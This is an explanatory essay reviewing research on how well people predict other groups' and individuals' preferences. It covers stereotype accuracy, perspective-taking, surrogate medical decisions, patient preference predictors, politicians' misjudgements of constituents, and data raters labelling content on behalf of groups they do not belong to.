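Exaggerating the difference between two groups can cancel most of the benefit of predicting its direction correctly. Across the ten scores, this crowd's predicted differences between conservatives and liberals correlate at 0.98 with the actual differences, and every sign is right, so its difference accuracy is almost perfect by either measure. But its predicted differences are off by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.68 for someone who assumed that the two groups didn't differ.

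Someone who doubles every true difference makes the same size of error as someone who predicts no difference at all. Anyone who more than doubles them would be more accurate assuming that the groups are identical. In the example of the four draft replies, groups A and B differ by 10 points on each reply. A proxy who predicts a 30-point difference in the right direction every time has perfect difference accuracy by correlation and sign, but is off by 20 points on each reply. The proxy who copies A's figures, and so predicts no difference, is off by only 10 points.

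The crowd's predictions are still useful, because halving all the predicted differences would have cut the average error from 0.66 to 0.13. But nobody could have known to halve them without some real answers to compare them with.

### Are stereotypes accurate?

The psychologist Lee Jussim has long argued that his field underrates people's knowledge of other groups. In *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* (2017), he concludes that people's perceptions of groups are at least moderately accurate, and often highly so. In *Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions of Groups and Individuals*, Jussim, Jarret Crawford and Rachel Rubinstein call stereotype accuracy one of the largest and most replicable findings in social psychology.

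Jussim's main complaint in SPSP's *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects* is that psychologists usually demonstrate a biased way of thinking and then presume that it leads to wrong beliefs, without comparing the beliefs with reality. Hoch's results on projection showed that this complaint is fair, but it doesn't apply to Graham and colleagues or to Bursztyn and Yang, who compared people's beliefs with measured answers.

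Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides measure accuracy differently. In *Pervasive Stereotype Accuracy* (2019), Jussim reviews studies using both correlations and discrepancy scores, which measure how far a belief is from the truth. Jussim also separates personal accuracy (one person's beliefs) from consensual accuracy (the average belief of many people). Averaging hides differences between individuals and correlation doesn't measure exaggeration, so a crowd's average beliefs can correlate almost perfectly with the truth while few of its members come close to the right figure. The 0.98 for liberals and conservatives is a consensual correlation, about the most flattering measure available. Bursztyn and Yang's test is much stricter because it measures how many individuals got close to the true value.

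Jussim's side of the argument is somewhat reassuring for a decision-maker who wants to know which group cares more about something, but much less so for one who needs to know how many people in a group approve of it.

People don't always exaggerate the differences between groups. Graham and colleagues cite a 1995 review by McCauley that found only weak support for the claim that stereotypes exaggerate real differences. In a 1978 study by McCauley and Stitt, white students estimated the characteristics of Black students fairly accurately and, if anything, underestimated the differences between the groups. Graham and colleagues suggest that people may play down racial differences to avoid seeming prejudiced, but feel no need to do so when judging political opponents. Halving the predicted differences would have made those students' estimates worse, although it would have worked well for liberals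 and conservatives.

Hostility is probably not the only reason people exaggerate political differences. In Graham and colleagues' sample, liberals predicted differences about 2.4 times their true size, conservatives about 1.6 times, and moderates, who had less reason to dislike either side, about 1.4 times. *How opinion variation among in-groups can skew perceptions of ideological polarization* proposes that the range of opinion within people's own group shapes how far away other opinions seem, which could happen without hostility.

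Bursztyn and Yang also discuss the possibility that people form an impression of a group from whatever is distinctive about it. Suppose 30 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of another hold some view. Because the view is three times as common in the first group, people may think of it as what that group believes, although 70 per cent of the group don't hold it. They would then greatly overestimate how many of the group's members hold the view, even though they know which group holds it more often.

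## Does trying to take the other group's perspective help?

Perspective-taking means imagining how another person or group sees something, without getting new information from them. People who know that their own preferences may mislead them are often advised to try it. In experiments, perspective-taking has not reliably made predictions more accurate, and it may make them slightly less accurate. Asking the other person works much better. But nearly all the experiments tested predictions about individuals, so it is unclear how well either approach works for groups.

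Most of the evidence comes from 25 experiments that Eyal, Steffel and Epley report in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018). They first described one of eight tests, such as predicting which activities a partner likes, to 336 online workers, and asked whether people who imagined being the person they were judging would do better than people who simply took the test. About 68 per cent expected imagining to help, 16 per cent expected it to hurt, and 16 per cent expected no difference.

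### The tasks and the instructions

In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers from pictures or short videos, for example by naming the emotion in a face or posture or by distinguishing real smiles from fake ones. Those told to imagine being the stranger took longer and said they had tried harder to adopt the stranger's perspective. Overall they got fewer answers right, by 0.26 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small effect. But they knew only what they could see of the strangers.

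Experiments 16 to 24 are more relevant to preferences because pairs of participants predicted each other's answers. Couples predicted how much their partner liked 37 activities, such as bowling or doing the dishes, or how much their partner agreed with 21 opinion statements from Hoch's study. Strangers who had just had a short conversation predicted each other's ratings of films, sexist jokes, dating-advice videos or works of art. In the last experiment, MBA students acted out a performance appraisal and predicted each other's impressions of it.

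Eyal and colleagues either gave control participants no advice or told them to use whatever strategy they thought best. They told the other participants that it was very important to put themselves in their partner's shoes. For several tasks, they also asked these participants to think about their partner's personality, background and tastes.

The instruction did not help. Participants who received it made slightly larger errors on average (d = 0.16, 95 per cent interval 0.03 to 0.30). For instance, when strangers predicted each other's film ratings, they were off by 1.20 points on a five-point scale with the instruction and 1.03 without it. Two other measures showed no reliable effect. With the instruction, the correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.10 standard deviations lower (interval from 0.25 lower to 0.05 higher), and the number of exactly correct predictions was 0.01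 lower (interval from 0.23 lower to 0.20 higher).

The evidence that perspective-taking does harm is fairly weak. The figure of 0.16 combines 13 comparisons as if they were separate, but four of them come from the same 101 MBA students, so the interval is probably a little too narrow. The results also varied, even between two experiments that used the same list of activities with couples. The instruction reduced the average error from 1.21 to 1.15 points in one but increased it from 1.13 to 1.33 in the other.

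Each experiment had only about 40 people per condition, so any one of them could easily have missed a modest improvement. Taken together, though, their intervals are consistent with a small improvement at most.

However, the control participants were also trying to predict what another person thought, so the experiments can't show what happens when people consider views they would otherwise have ignored. Eyal and colleagues give the example of a politician drafting a policy. Perspective-taking might remind the politician to use what he or she already knows about citizens' attitudes, but it would not make that knowledge more accurate.

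### Why imagining doesn't help

Imagining another person's perspective may lead people to rely less on their own preference, but it gives them no new information to use instead.

The clearest evidence that taking another person's perspective makes people rely less on their own view comes from a task in which that view is certain to be wrong. In a story, a girl named Vicki puts her violin in a blue container, and her sister moves it to a red one while Vicki is outside. Participants estimated the chance that Vicki would look in each container first. Those who imagined being Vicki gave a lower chance to the red container, where they knew the violin was (d = 0.28).

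For preferences and opinions, telling people to take the other person's perspective reduced projection only slightly, and the reduction was not statistically significant overall. The reduction was large in one experiment with couples, where the correlation between people's own opinions and their predictions fell from 0.57 to 0.37, but their average error barely changed (1.52 points, against 1.56 in the control condition). They got more predictions exactly right (6.0 out of 21, against 4.9). When Eyal and colleagues used the same statements with other couples, however, the instructed participants got fewer right (4.0, against 4.6).

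In seven of the experiments, Eyal and colleagues told some participants to do the opposite and assume that the other person saw things exactly as they did. These participants projected their own views much more (d = 0.64) but were not significantly less accurate. Their own views were apparently about as good a guide as whatever they would have used otherwise. This fits Hoch's finding that most spouses would have predicted better by assuming more agreement.

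Imagining another group's perspective can also lead people to rely more on a false belief about that group. Behavioral Scientist's *Be Mindwise* warns that carefully considering the other side's perspective magnifies the consequences of any mistake about it. Eyal and colleagues cite a 2006 study of competitive negotiations in which people who took their opponents' perspective overestimated how selfish those opponents would be. The political partisans who expected too much hostility from their rivals could easily make the same mistake.

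### Why some studies make it look effective

Many studies of perspective-taking use pairs of people whose views are known to differ, such as buyers and sellers, givers and receivers of gifts, or Democrats and Republicans. In these studies, anything that makes people project their own views less will make their predictions more accurate, whether or not they understand the other side any better.

Suppose the majorities of two parties agree on five questions and disagree on five others. A member of one party predicts that the other party's majority will agree with her own on every question, so she gets five of the ten right. After being told to take the other party's perspective, she reverses four of her predictions. She doesn't know which questions the parties disagree on, and only two of the four happen to be disputed. She now gets two of the five disputed questions right instead of none,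 but three of the other five instead of all five, so her total is still five out of ten. A researcher who tested her only on the disputed questions would think the instruction had worked.

To show that she understood the other party better, a participant would have to reverse more of her predictions on questions where the parties disagree than on questions where they agree. Researchers can test this only if they ask both kinds of question.

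### Asking instead of imagining

In their final experiment, Eyal and colleagues compared perspective-taking with what they call "perspective getting", or obtaining the other person's view directly. They recruited 104 couples who had been together for an average of ten years. One partner predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale.

Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about all the statements, or about only the odd-numbered or even-numbered ones. The control group did neither. After the partners were separated, the predictors made their predictions and estimated how many were exactly right.

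| What the predictor did first | Average error (points) | Correlation with partner's answers | Exactly right, out of 20 | Predictor's own estimate of number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 1.46 | 0.50 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 0.39 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 1.15 | 0.65 | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 1.21 | 0.66 | 6.4 | 13.5 |
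| Asked about every statement | 0.88 | 0.81 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

People who asked their partner about every statement made errors about 40 per cent smaller than the control group's. Those who imagined their partner's day made larger errors than the control group, though on the other two accuracy measures the difference could have been due to chance. Even after ten years together and the imagination exercise, they got only about four predictions exactly right, compared with about three for random guessing.

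Unsurprisingly, people predict an answer better after hearing it. The predictors only had to turn their partner's words into a number, yet they got fewer than half exactly right. The conversations also gave them no general insight into their partners, since those who asked about half the statements improved only on that half. This is partly because the questionnaire was designed to keep its statements unrelated. People would probably learn more about questions they hadn't discussed if the answers were related.

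People didn't notice how much asking had helped. Their confidence did not differ significantly between conditions, and on average they thought they had made 13.7 correct predictions when they had made 6.2. Epley and Eyal (2019), in *Through a looking glass, darkly*, conclude that people are likely to undervalue the most effective methods because they can't tell which ones are working.

### What people learn from feedback

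A proxy who can't ask the other person might instead learn from being corrected. Payne and colleagues tested this in two experiments. Participants again used a real person's answer to one statement to predict that person's answer to another.

In the first experiment, half of the 142 participants then saw eight of their wrong predictions alongside the correct answers, while the rest saw eight wrong predictions without learning that they were wrong. Everyone could then change 16 other predictions, about different people. Those who received feedback were no more accurate. They were less confident, but their confidence was no better a guide to which of their answers were right.

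This was a weak test of whether people can learn about a group. There were only eight corrections, each about a different person's view on a different subject. The researchers also defined the out-group separately for each statement, so there was no single out-group to learn about. But even Krueger and Clement's much fuller feedback about one population didn't significantly reduce projection.

The second experiment seems more encouraging. Its 90 participants learned whether each of their 40 predictions was right or wrong, but not the correct answer, and could then revise it. Their predictions about both in-group and out-group members became more accurate. Payne and colleagues conclude that feedback about particular individuals helps people understand those individuals.

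But the participants were answering the same questions about the same people a second time. Someone who gets 45 per cent right the first time can reach 59 per cent by keeping the right answers and replacing each wrong one with a random choice from the four remaining options. The participants beat this benchmark, but a person who learns that "slightly agree" is wrong doesn't need much insight to try "strongly agree". The researchers also dropped the 13 per cent of trials on which participants kept a wrong answer, which makes the improvement look larger.

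Confidence rose significantly only for in-group members, but its correlation with accuracy rose for both groups and became about equal between them. These results have the same problem, because participants had just learned which of their original answers were right and so had good reason to be more confident about those. The experiment doesn't show that they would judge their own accuracy any better on a new question.

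There is better evidence that people can learn about one individual. *Nuancing Perspective* (2021) reports studies with 398 participants in total. Participants who learned how a person had rated their own past emotions later understood that person's emotions more accurately than a control group did. This result does not establish whether they would also understand other people better.

### Does any of this apply to groups?

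Perspective-taking could be either more or less useful for predicting a group's average than for predicting one person's answer. Imagining a person's perspective won't reveal their quirks, but these mostly cancel out in an average. General knowledge about the group therefore matters more, and a reminder to use it might help. But a group has no single perspective to take, so people may picture a member who comes easily to mind, and that member is a poor guide to how many of the others agree.

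Graham and colleagues' participants did something like perspective-taking when they answered as a "typical" liberal or conservative, and they exaggerated the differences between the two groups. But the study had no comparison group that only estimated each side's average answers, so perspective-taking may not have caused the exaggeration.

Hattula, Herzog and colleagues (2015), in *Managerial Empathy Facilitates Egocentric Predictions of Consumer Preferences*, tested perspective-taking instructions with a group as the target, in four studies of 480 experienced marketing managers. The managers first gave their own preferences about a product or campaign. Half then described a typical consumer and imagined that person's reactions, and all of them predicted what consumers would want. Those who had imagined a consumer projected their own preferences more, though such instructions are meant to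 reduce projection. The researchers' explanation is that managers are consumers too, so thinking about a consumer brings their own tastes to mind.

More projection does not always make predictions less accurate, and it might even help a manager with ordinary tastes. Managers who took the consumer's perspective also used market research less, which is more worrying. Imagining the group led them to pay less attention to real information about it.

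Hattula and colleagues found that managers projected less when explicitly told to suppress their own tastes while taking the consumer's perspective. Later research by three of the same authors suggests that this doesn't always help. According to the American Marketing Association's *How Marketers Can Make Better Decisions by Avoiding the False Consensus Effect*, ignoring their own preferences worked for marketers who were sure of them but backfired for those whose preferences were vague, as they often are for new products. Reducing projection could cut marketers' errors about their target consumers by more than half.

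Asking is also harder with a group, because enough of its members have to be asked. A husband can learn his wife's opinion by asking her, but a man who wants to know what women prefer and asks only one has a sample of one. In the example of the four draft replies, a sample of one was a far worse guide than copying the other group's figures.

To find out whether perspective-taking helps with groups, researchers would need to survey a representative sample of a group, using questions they had not chosen for producing disagreement. They could then randomly assign outsiders to predict the group's averages with no advice, after imagining the group's perspective, or after hearing from a few of its members. They would also need to measure difference accuracy, because people who project less onto a group could predict its averages better without knowing where it differs from their own. To reliably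 detect an effect of d = 0.16, they would need about 600 people per condition, roughly 15 times as many as Eyal and colleagues typically had.

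## Do relatives and elected representatives predict well for those they speak for?

Relatives predict patients' treatment choices correctly only about two times in three, and assuming that a patient wants what most people want can work just as well. Elected representatives also make large errors about what their constituents want, mostly in one direction. Both ought to predict better than the strangers and students in most experiments, because a relative who decides for an unconscious patient may have known the patient for decades, and representatives can ask their constituents and may lose their jobs if they misjudge them.

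### How often relatives are right

Most American states tell doctors to turn to a surrogate when a patient can't decide. The surrogate is either someone the patient named or the next of kin. They should make the decision the patient would have made, a rule called substituted judgement. Because an unconscious patient can't say whether the surrogate got it right, researchers use hypothetical cases with people who can still answer. They might ask someone whether they would want doctors to restart their heart if a stroke had left them in a coma, then ask their surrogate to predict the answer.

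In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) summarise their systematic review from the year before, which covered 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than those the law would have assigned, and in several studies doctors did worse than either.

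*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* (Bravo, Arcand and colleagues, 2012) gives more of the review's figures. The 95 per cent interval around the average ran from 63 to 72 per cent. Surrogates were right 79 per cent of the time about treatment in the patient's current health, but only 58 per cent of the time about treatment if the patient developed dementia. This gap is worrying because people with dementia are especially likely to need a surrogate.

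*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024), a later review, found a higher median accuracy for relatives, 71 per cent, with about half of the studies between 64 and 75. This does not necessarily mean that relatives have improved, because several of the studies date from the 1990s and some measured knowledge of a person's values rather than of treatment choices. The highest score, 100 per cent, came from a group of eight pairs.

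Partners also tend to think they know more than they do. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, asked 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over what their partner would want at the end of life, and compared the answers with the partner's own. Between 35 and 81 per cent were exactly right, depending on the question, while more than 80 per cent thought they knew their partner's wishes "rather" or "very" well. Partners also rated the importance of 11 wishes, and the average person predicted 5.1 of those ratings exactly. People who said they knew their partner's wishes very well got only 0.66 more right than people who said they knew little or nothing.

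### Does talking about it beforehand help?

The 2006 review found that discussing treatment beforehand did not make surrogates more accurate, but the randomised trials that Bravo and colleagues describe had mixed results. In one, patients filled in an advance directive (written instructions about future treatment) in front of their surrogate and explained their choices, and the surrogates predicted no better afterwards. In another, with 171 pairs, a nurse met each pair in one group twice and encouraged them to discuss what the patient would want in different medical situations. Surrogates in that group were right 84.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 and 58 per cent in the other two groups.

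Studies of dementia also have mixed results. Five of the articles in Clayton and colleagues' review found that planning or discussion made surrogates more accurate. Two others, each reporting on 2,750 pairs, found that it did not, though in one of them surrogates were less often unsure after a discussion.

One possible explanation is that people learn only about the questions they discuss, as the couples in Eyal and colleagues' last experiment did. Two sessions on particular medical situations should then help with similar situations in a questionnaire, while a single general conversation might not help at all. If that is right, the 84.5 per cent is probably too high for a real emergency that the couple never discussed.

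### When 96 per cent agreement means little

Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, gave four stroke scenarios to 200 emergency-department patients who were not there for a stroke, and to the person each patient would want as a surrogate. The first scenario offered a choice between tPA, a drug that dissolves clots, and no treatment. Patient and surrogate agreed in 192 of the 200 pairs (96 per cent), with both choosing the drug in 191 pairs and both refusing it in one. In the remaining eight pairs, only the patient chose the drug in four and only the surrogate chose it in four.

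Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was only 0.18. Of the patients, 195 chose the drug, or 97.5 per cent, and so did 195 of the surrogates. If somebody had shuffled the surrogates and paired them with patients at random, both would still have chosen the drug in 0.975 × 0.975 = 95.06 per cent of pairs, and both would have refused it in 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.06 per cent. Chance agreement is the sum, 95.12 per cent, so

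κ = (0.9600 − 0.9512) / (1 − 0.9512) = 0.18.

One in five patients whose surrogate refused the drug had refused it too, compared with one in 40 patients overall, so the surrogates did know something about what patients wanted. But they missed four of the five patients who didn't want the drug.

Bryant and colleagues argue that kappa is misleading when nearly everyone gives the same answer, and prefer a statistic called AC1, which was 0.96. AC1 puts chance agreement here at about 5 per cent, whereas kappa puts it at about 95. Which statistic is better depends on what the doctor wants to know. Following the surrogate's decision will nearly always give patients like these what they would have chosen, but a doctor who already knows that almost everyone wants the drug learns very little by asking the surrogate.

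A simpler test is to compare the surrogates with someone who always gives the most common answer. The middle column below comes from the patients' own choices.

| Choice offered | Surrogate agreed with patient | Most common answer matched patient | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
| Drug or clot-removal procedure | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 |
| Drug or standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 |
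| Drug or adaptive clinical trial | 49% | 58% | −0.02 |

In all four scenarios, the surrogates matched the patients less often than the patients' most common answer would have. The comparison is a little unfair in the last row, because nobody could have been sure in advance which answer would get 58 per cent. An adaptive trial assigns more patients to whichever treatment seems to be working, which is hard to explain to someone in an emergency department. The surrogates also had to choose for the patient and then say how sure they were that the patient had chosen the same, so some may have chosen what they thought best instead of predicting the patient's answer. Between the first scenario and the last, their average certainty fell only from 8.4 to 7.5 out of 10, while agreement fell by almost half.

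In the Swiss couples, people were best at predicting whether their partner would refuse life-prolonging treatment if recovery were unlikely. Meier and colleagues found that 81 per cent predicted this correctly. But nearly 95 per cent of the sample would refuse the treatment, so here too, people would have done better by simply assuming that their partner would refuse.

### What surrogates want for themselves and for the patient

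Surrogates often project their own wishes onto the patient. As with Hoch's married couples, this doesn't always make them less accurate. But surrogates may also choose what they want for the patient, usually survival, even when they know the patient's wishes.

Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2020), in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, asked 12 couples, together for 41 years on average, to imagine a life-threatening illness and a burdensome treatment that might restore the patient's health. If the treatment failed, the patient would die or, in other versions, survive bedbound or unaware. Each person gave the lowest chance of recovery at which they would accept treatment, once for themselves and once for their partner. On average, this was about 9 percentage points lower for their partner than for themselves.

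In interviews afterwards, nearly all of them said they had meant to follow their partner's wishes. When they didn't know those wishes, some fell back on what they had decided for themselves. The 9 points is a rough figure because there were so few couples, but Batteux and colleagues cite earlier experiments with results in the same direction. In those, people avoided a risk of death more for somebody else than for themselves. They had predicted that the other person's preferences were similar to their own, so better predictions would not have changed their decisions.

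Surrogates sometimes lean towards less intervention. When surrogates and patients in Bryant and colleagues' study disagreed about joining the standard clinical trial, about two thirds of the time the patient would have joined and the surrogate refused. In both studies, surrogates seem to have been more cautious than the person they spoke for would have been. Consulting several relatives instead of one would not remove an error that most of them share.

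### Predicting from similar patients

If the most common answer predicts a patient's choice as accurately as a relative does, a doctor could use other people's answers to make the prediction. Shalowitz and colleagues proposed a tool for this in 2007, now called a patient preference predictor. A doctor would enter the patient's illness and characteristics such as age, sex and education, and a computer would show what similar people had said they wanted.

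They didn't have the data to build it, so they tested a crude rule taken from American opinion surveys. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and will refuse it otherwise. On scenarios from the earlier studies, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 per cent.

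The rule's tie with surrogates is impressive because the rule uses no information about the patient except the prognosis. But Shalowitz and colleagues could test it only on life-saving treatments and on outcomes covered by the surveys. They think these scenarios were easier than the rest, since surrogates did 10 points better on them than overall. They also had to judge whether some vaguely worded scenarios described a good or a bad prognosis.

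Funer and Hempeler (2026) describe later proposals in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler set out a full proposal for predicting patients' preferences, using large surveys that link treatment preferences to personal characteristics. They suggested three ways to use the predictions: as something for doctors and families to discuss, as a default that a surrogate could overrule, or as a stronger default that only compelling reasons could override. Others later proposed using health records and social media. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed training a language model on the patient's own writing and records, so that doctors could question a kind of digital double.

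*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first working predictor built with machine learning. It used survey answers from 1,811 Swiss people to predict who would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information likely to be in a health record, and a third added personal preferences. All three predicted this more accurately than the people's partners did, and the best accuracy was 70.6 per cent.

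The partners' predictions were easy to beat. Meier and colleagues used the same Swiss survey, and 63 per cent of their sample wanted resuscitation, so always predicting "yes" would have been right about that often. The models improved on that by perhaps 7 or 8 percentage points. Some of the partners' failures may also have been cases where they said they didn't know. In the same sample, 27 per cent of partners were wrong about resuscitation, and others ticked "I have no idea", an option that a statistical model doesn't have.

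The published tests of language models use simulated patients. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues generated 50 synthetic patients from the answers of cancer survivors. Each synthetic patient chose between pairs of treatments that differed in survival, side effects and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted 20 others with 70.5 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy was 64 per cent after seeing ten choices and 53 per cent after five, which is barely better than chance.

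The same team did better with kidney transplants. In their May 2026 poster, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues report that GPT-4 predicted 75.5 per cent of choices by 605 synthetic patients after seeing one earlier choice by each, and 80.0 per cent after seeing five. Since one choice gives little information about a patient, most of this accuracy probably came from features that almost everyone would want in a kidney, and knowledge of the individual probably added only a few points.

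Neither result shows that a language model can replace a relative. A statistical model generated the synthetic patients' answers, so GPT-4 had to infer that model's weights rather than a real person's preferences, and no relatives tried to predict the same answers. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one might do better. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, say they have not yet finished or formally tested a detailed prototype of their own predictor. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a tool in development that would learn a person's priorities by taking them through scenarios.

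### Does an accurate prediction have any authority?

Many ethicists would object to letting a predictor decide even if it beat relatives, because respecting people means more than giving them what they would have picked. Funer and Hempeler argue that an advance directive is not only evidence of what a patient wants but also an act of will, and that this gives it a moral weight that evidence lacks. A prediction is only evidence, however accurate it becomes. They would rather developers worked on digital tools that help people plan ahead, so that fewer patients need a prediction.

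This is a good reason to put a patient's written instructions above any prediction, but a much weaker reason to prefer a daughter's guess to a computer's, because her guess is not her father's decision either. Earp and colleagues accept that autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences. They rank their predictor below explicit instructions and propose it for patients who left none.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* raises a separate objection, that treatment should be based on a patient's own values and not on population-level correlations with race, age or class. A 70-year-old might fairly resent doctors for stopping his treatment because other 70-year-olds would want that, even if he would have agreed with the decision. The personalised predictor is meant to answer this objection by learning from the patient's own words. But critics doubt that a language model can grasp a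 person's reasons, and some point out that what people post online may not reflect what they think.

The family might also have authority that doesn't depend on accuracy. The patient may have chosen the surrogate, and may care more about who decides than about the decision itself. Shalowitz and colleagues recognised this in 2007 and suggested letting people state in an advance directive whether they want a relative or a predictor to decide. Other writers have since suggested that a predictor could draft the directive itself, which the person would correct and approve while still able to. Either arrangement would largely answer the objection about will because the patient would have made a decision, but it would help only people who plan ahead.

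In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for someone else. Of these, 21 supported using a predictor, assuming it would make surrogates more accurate. One woman who had been married for over 60 years thought it might reassure people that they weren't alone. But 24 said that the surrogate should decide whether and how to use it. Five feared that hospitals might use it to deny expensive care, and five said they didn't need it because they already knew what the patient wanted, though the Swiss results give some reason to doubt this.

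The paper is inconsistent about why five people opposed the predictor. Its abstract says that all five made decisions according to the patient's best interests, but the results section reports this for only two. The sample was small and not random. Wendler, who co-wrote the paper, helped invent the predictor, though the interviewer had no part in developing it.

Howard and colleagues see a conflict with what patients want. In earlier surveys, most patients preferred the method that would predict their wishes most accurately, even over one that would spare their family stress. Most also wanted their family to make the decisions. These preferences conflict when the family and the predictor disagree. Some critics think families would defer to the predictor in practice, because few surrogates would dare to overrule a tool that everyone believed was more accurate than they were.

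### Politicians misjudge voters in the same direction

Elected representatives have clearer authority than relatives do, because constituents voted for them. They may deliberately vote against their constituents' wishes if they think the constituents are wrong. But a politician who wants to follow public opinion, or to know the consequences of defying it, has to estimate it first.

In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 American state-level politicians, including candidates, in 2012 and 2014. They asked the politicians to estimate support in their own districts for policies on nine issues, then compared the estimates with district opinion modelled from large national surveys. Politicians in both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they actually were, and Republicans' errors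 were larger. In an earlier analysis of the 2012 survey, conservative politicians overestimated support for conservative positions by more than 20 points on average, and liberal politicians by several points. Republicans also gave more conservative estimates than Democrats in the same district, so differences between districts can't explain the gap between the parties.

Congressional staff make similar mistakes. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed about 100 senior staff on five issues, including carbon emissions and the minimum wage. They reported in the *New York Times* in 2018 that 92 per cent underestimated their constituents' support for background checks on gun sales. Staff also projected their own views onto constituents.

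The bias also appears outside the United States. In *Inaccurate Politicians*, Stefaan Walgrave and colleagues (2023) found that 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland made large errors, regularly got the majority view wrong, and misjudged both their own party's voters and the general public. Using the same interviews, Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues (2024) found that most of the politicians thought voters were more right-wing than they were.

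The size of these errors depends on treating survey answers as the truth. National surveys put support for background checks at around 90 per cent, but in 2016 referendums they only just passed in Nevada and failed in Maine. A Nevada legislator who guessed 50 per cent would have been about 40 points below the survey figure but almost exactly right about the vote. Politicians may be estimating what opinion would be after a campaign. This could explain part of the error on guns, but it less obviously explains a rightward error across many issues and five countries.

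### Contact, expertise and incentives

Politicians hear from constituents constantly, but not from a random sample of them. Broockman and Skovron found that Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact legislators, particularly Republican legislators. Suppose a district is evenly split on a policy, but opponents write to their representative twice as often as supporters, so two thirds of the letters oppose it. More letters in the same proportion would make the representative more confident in that figure but no more accurate. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found that staff who relied more on business and conservative groups for information had more skewed perceptions of what constituents wanted. But staff who already thought their district was conservative might also have sought out those groups.

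Experience doesn't seem to help much either. Walgrave and colleagues asked ordinary citizens the same questions, and the citizens were almost as accurate as the politicians. Doctors see many more seriously ill patients than most families do, but they predict patients' wishes less accurately than relatives do.

Politicians and relatives already have very strong reasons to predict accurately, so lack of motivation is unlikely to be the main problem. Better information might help if people used it. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021), Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 American legislators access to a website showing opinion in their own districts. Only 11 per cent looked at it, and those who did were no more accurate afterwards.

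An earlier experiment in New Mexico had more success. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson (2011) surveyed voters about a spending proposal that the legislature would soon consider, and sent the district results to randomly chosen legislators. Those legislators were more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. They had received a single figure about an upcoming vote, whereas Kalla and Porter's legislators had to visit a website to find out what their constituents thought about issues that might never come up.

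## Can raters label data on behalf of a group they do not belong to?

Unlike relatives and politicians, raters who label data for AI systems often have no connection to the people they speak for, and a developer may treat their labels as another group's opinion without telling them. Such labels are too harsh about some groups and too lenient about others, so no single correction fixes them. Asking raters to predict the group's answers gives steadier estimates but leaves a large bias, which a few labels from the group can reduce. Nearly all the evidence concerns offensive language, though, rather than the comparisons of model outputs that developers use most.

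### Too harsh about some groups, too lenient about others

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had 828 people in the United States rate how toxic 6,822 short posts were, from 1 to 5. The posts came from a machine-written dataset, and many had an invented conversation around them. Each post concerned one of eight groups, such as Muslims or women. Three members of that group and three outsiders rated each post.

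Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 per cent of posts, and it was usually the outsiders who called the post toxic. Outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members did, but rated posts about Asians as less toxic. For posts about Latinos, Mexicans and Muslims, the disagreements were split about equally between the two directions.

The 27.5 per cent figure overstates the difference between the groups, because two panels from the same group would also disagree on some posts. Suppose 60 per cent of a group find a post toxic. A majority of a three-person panel will call it toxic 65 per cent of the time, so two such panels will disagree 46 per cent of the time. Few posts are that divisive, but agreement among these raters was low. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does but allows any number of raters, was between 0.30 and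 0.47 depending on the group. By a rough calculation, two panels from a group with that level of agreement would disagree on about a fifth to a quarter of posts. The direction of the disagreements is better evidence of a real difference between groups, because chance alone would make outsiders too lenient about as often as too harsh.

It is less clear what the outsiders got wrong, because when asked how toxic, offensive or harmful a comment was to the group, they could have given their own reaction or a guess at the group's. The raters who did belong to the groups also weren't a representative sample of them. For example, 90 per cent of the Jewish raters were men.

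Suvarna and colleagues also trained the same small language model on different sets of labels and tested how often it matched the members' verdicts on 669 new posts. It matched 64.3 per cent of them without training, 72.3 per cent after training on outsiders' labels, and 75.2 per cent after training on members' labels. Training on outsiders' labels therefore produced most of the improvement that training on members' labels did. The remaining gap is about 20 posts, and some of it may be due to chance.

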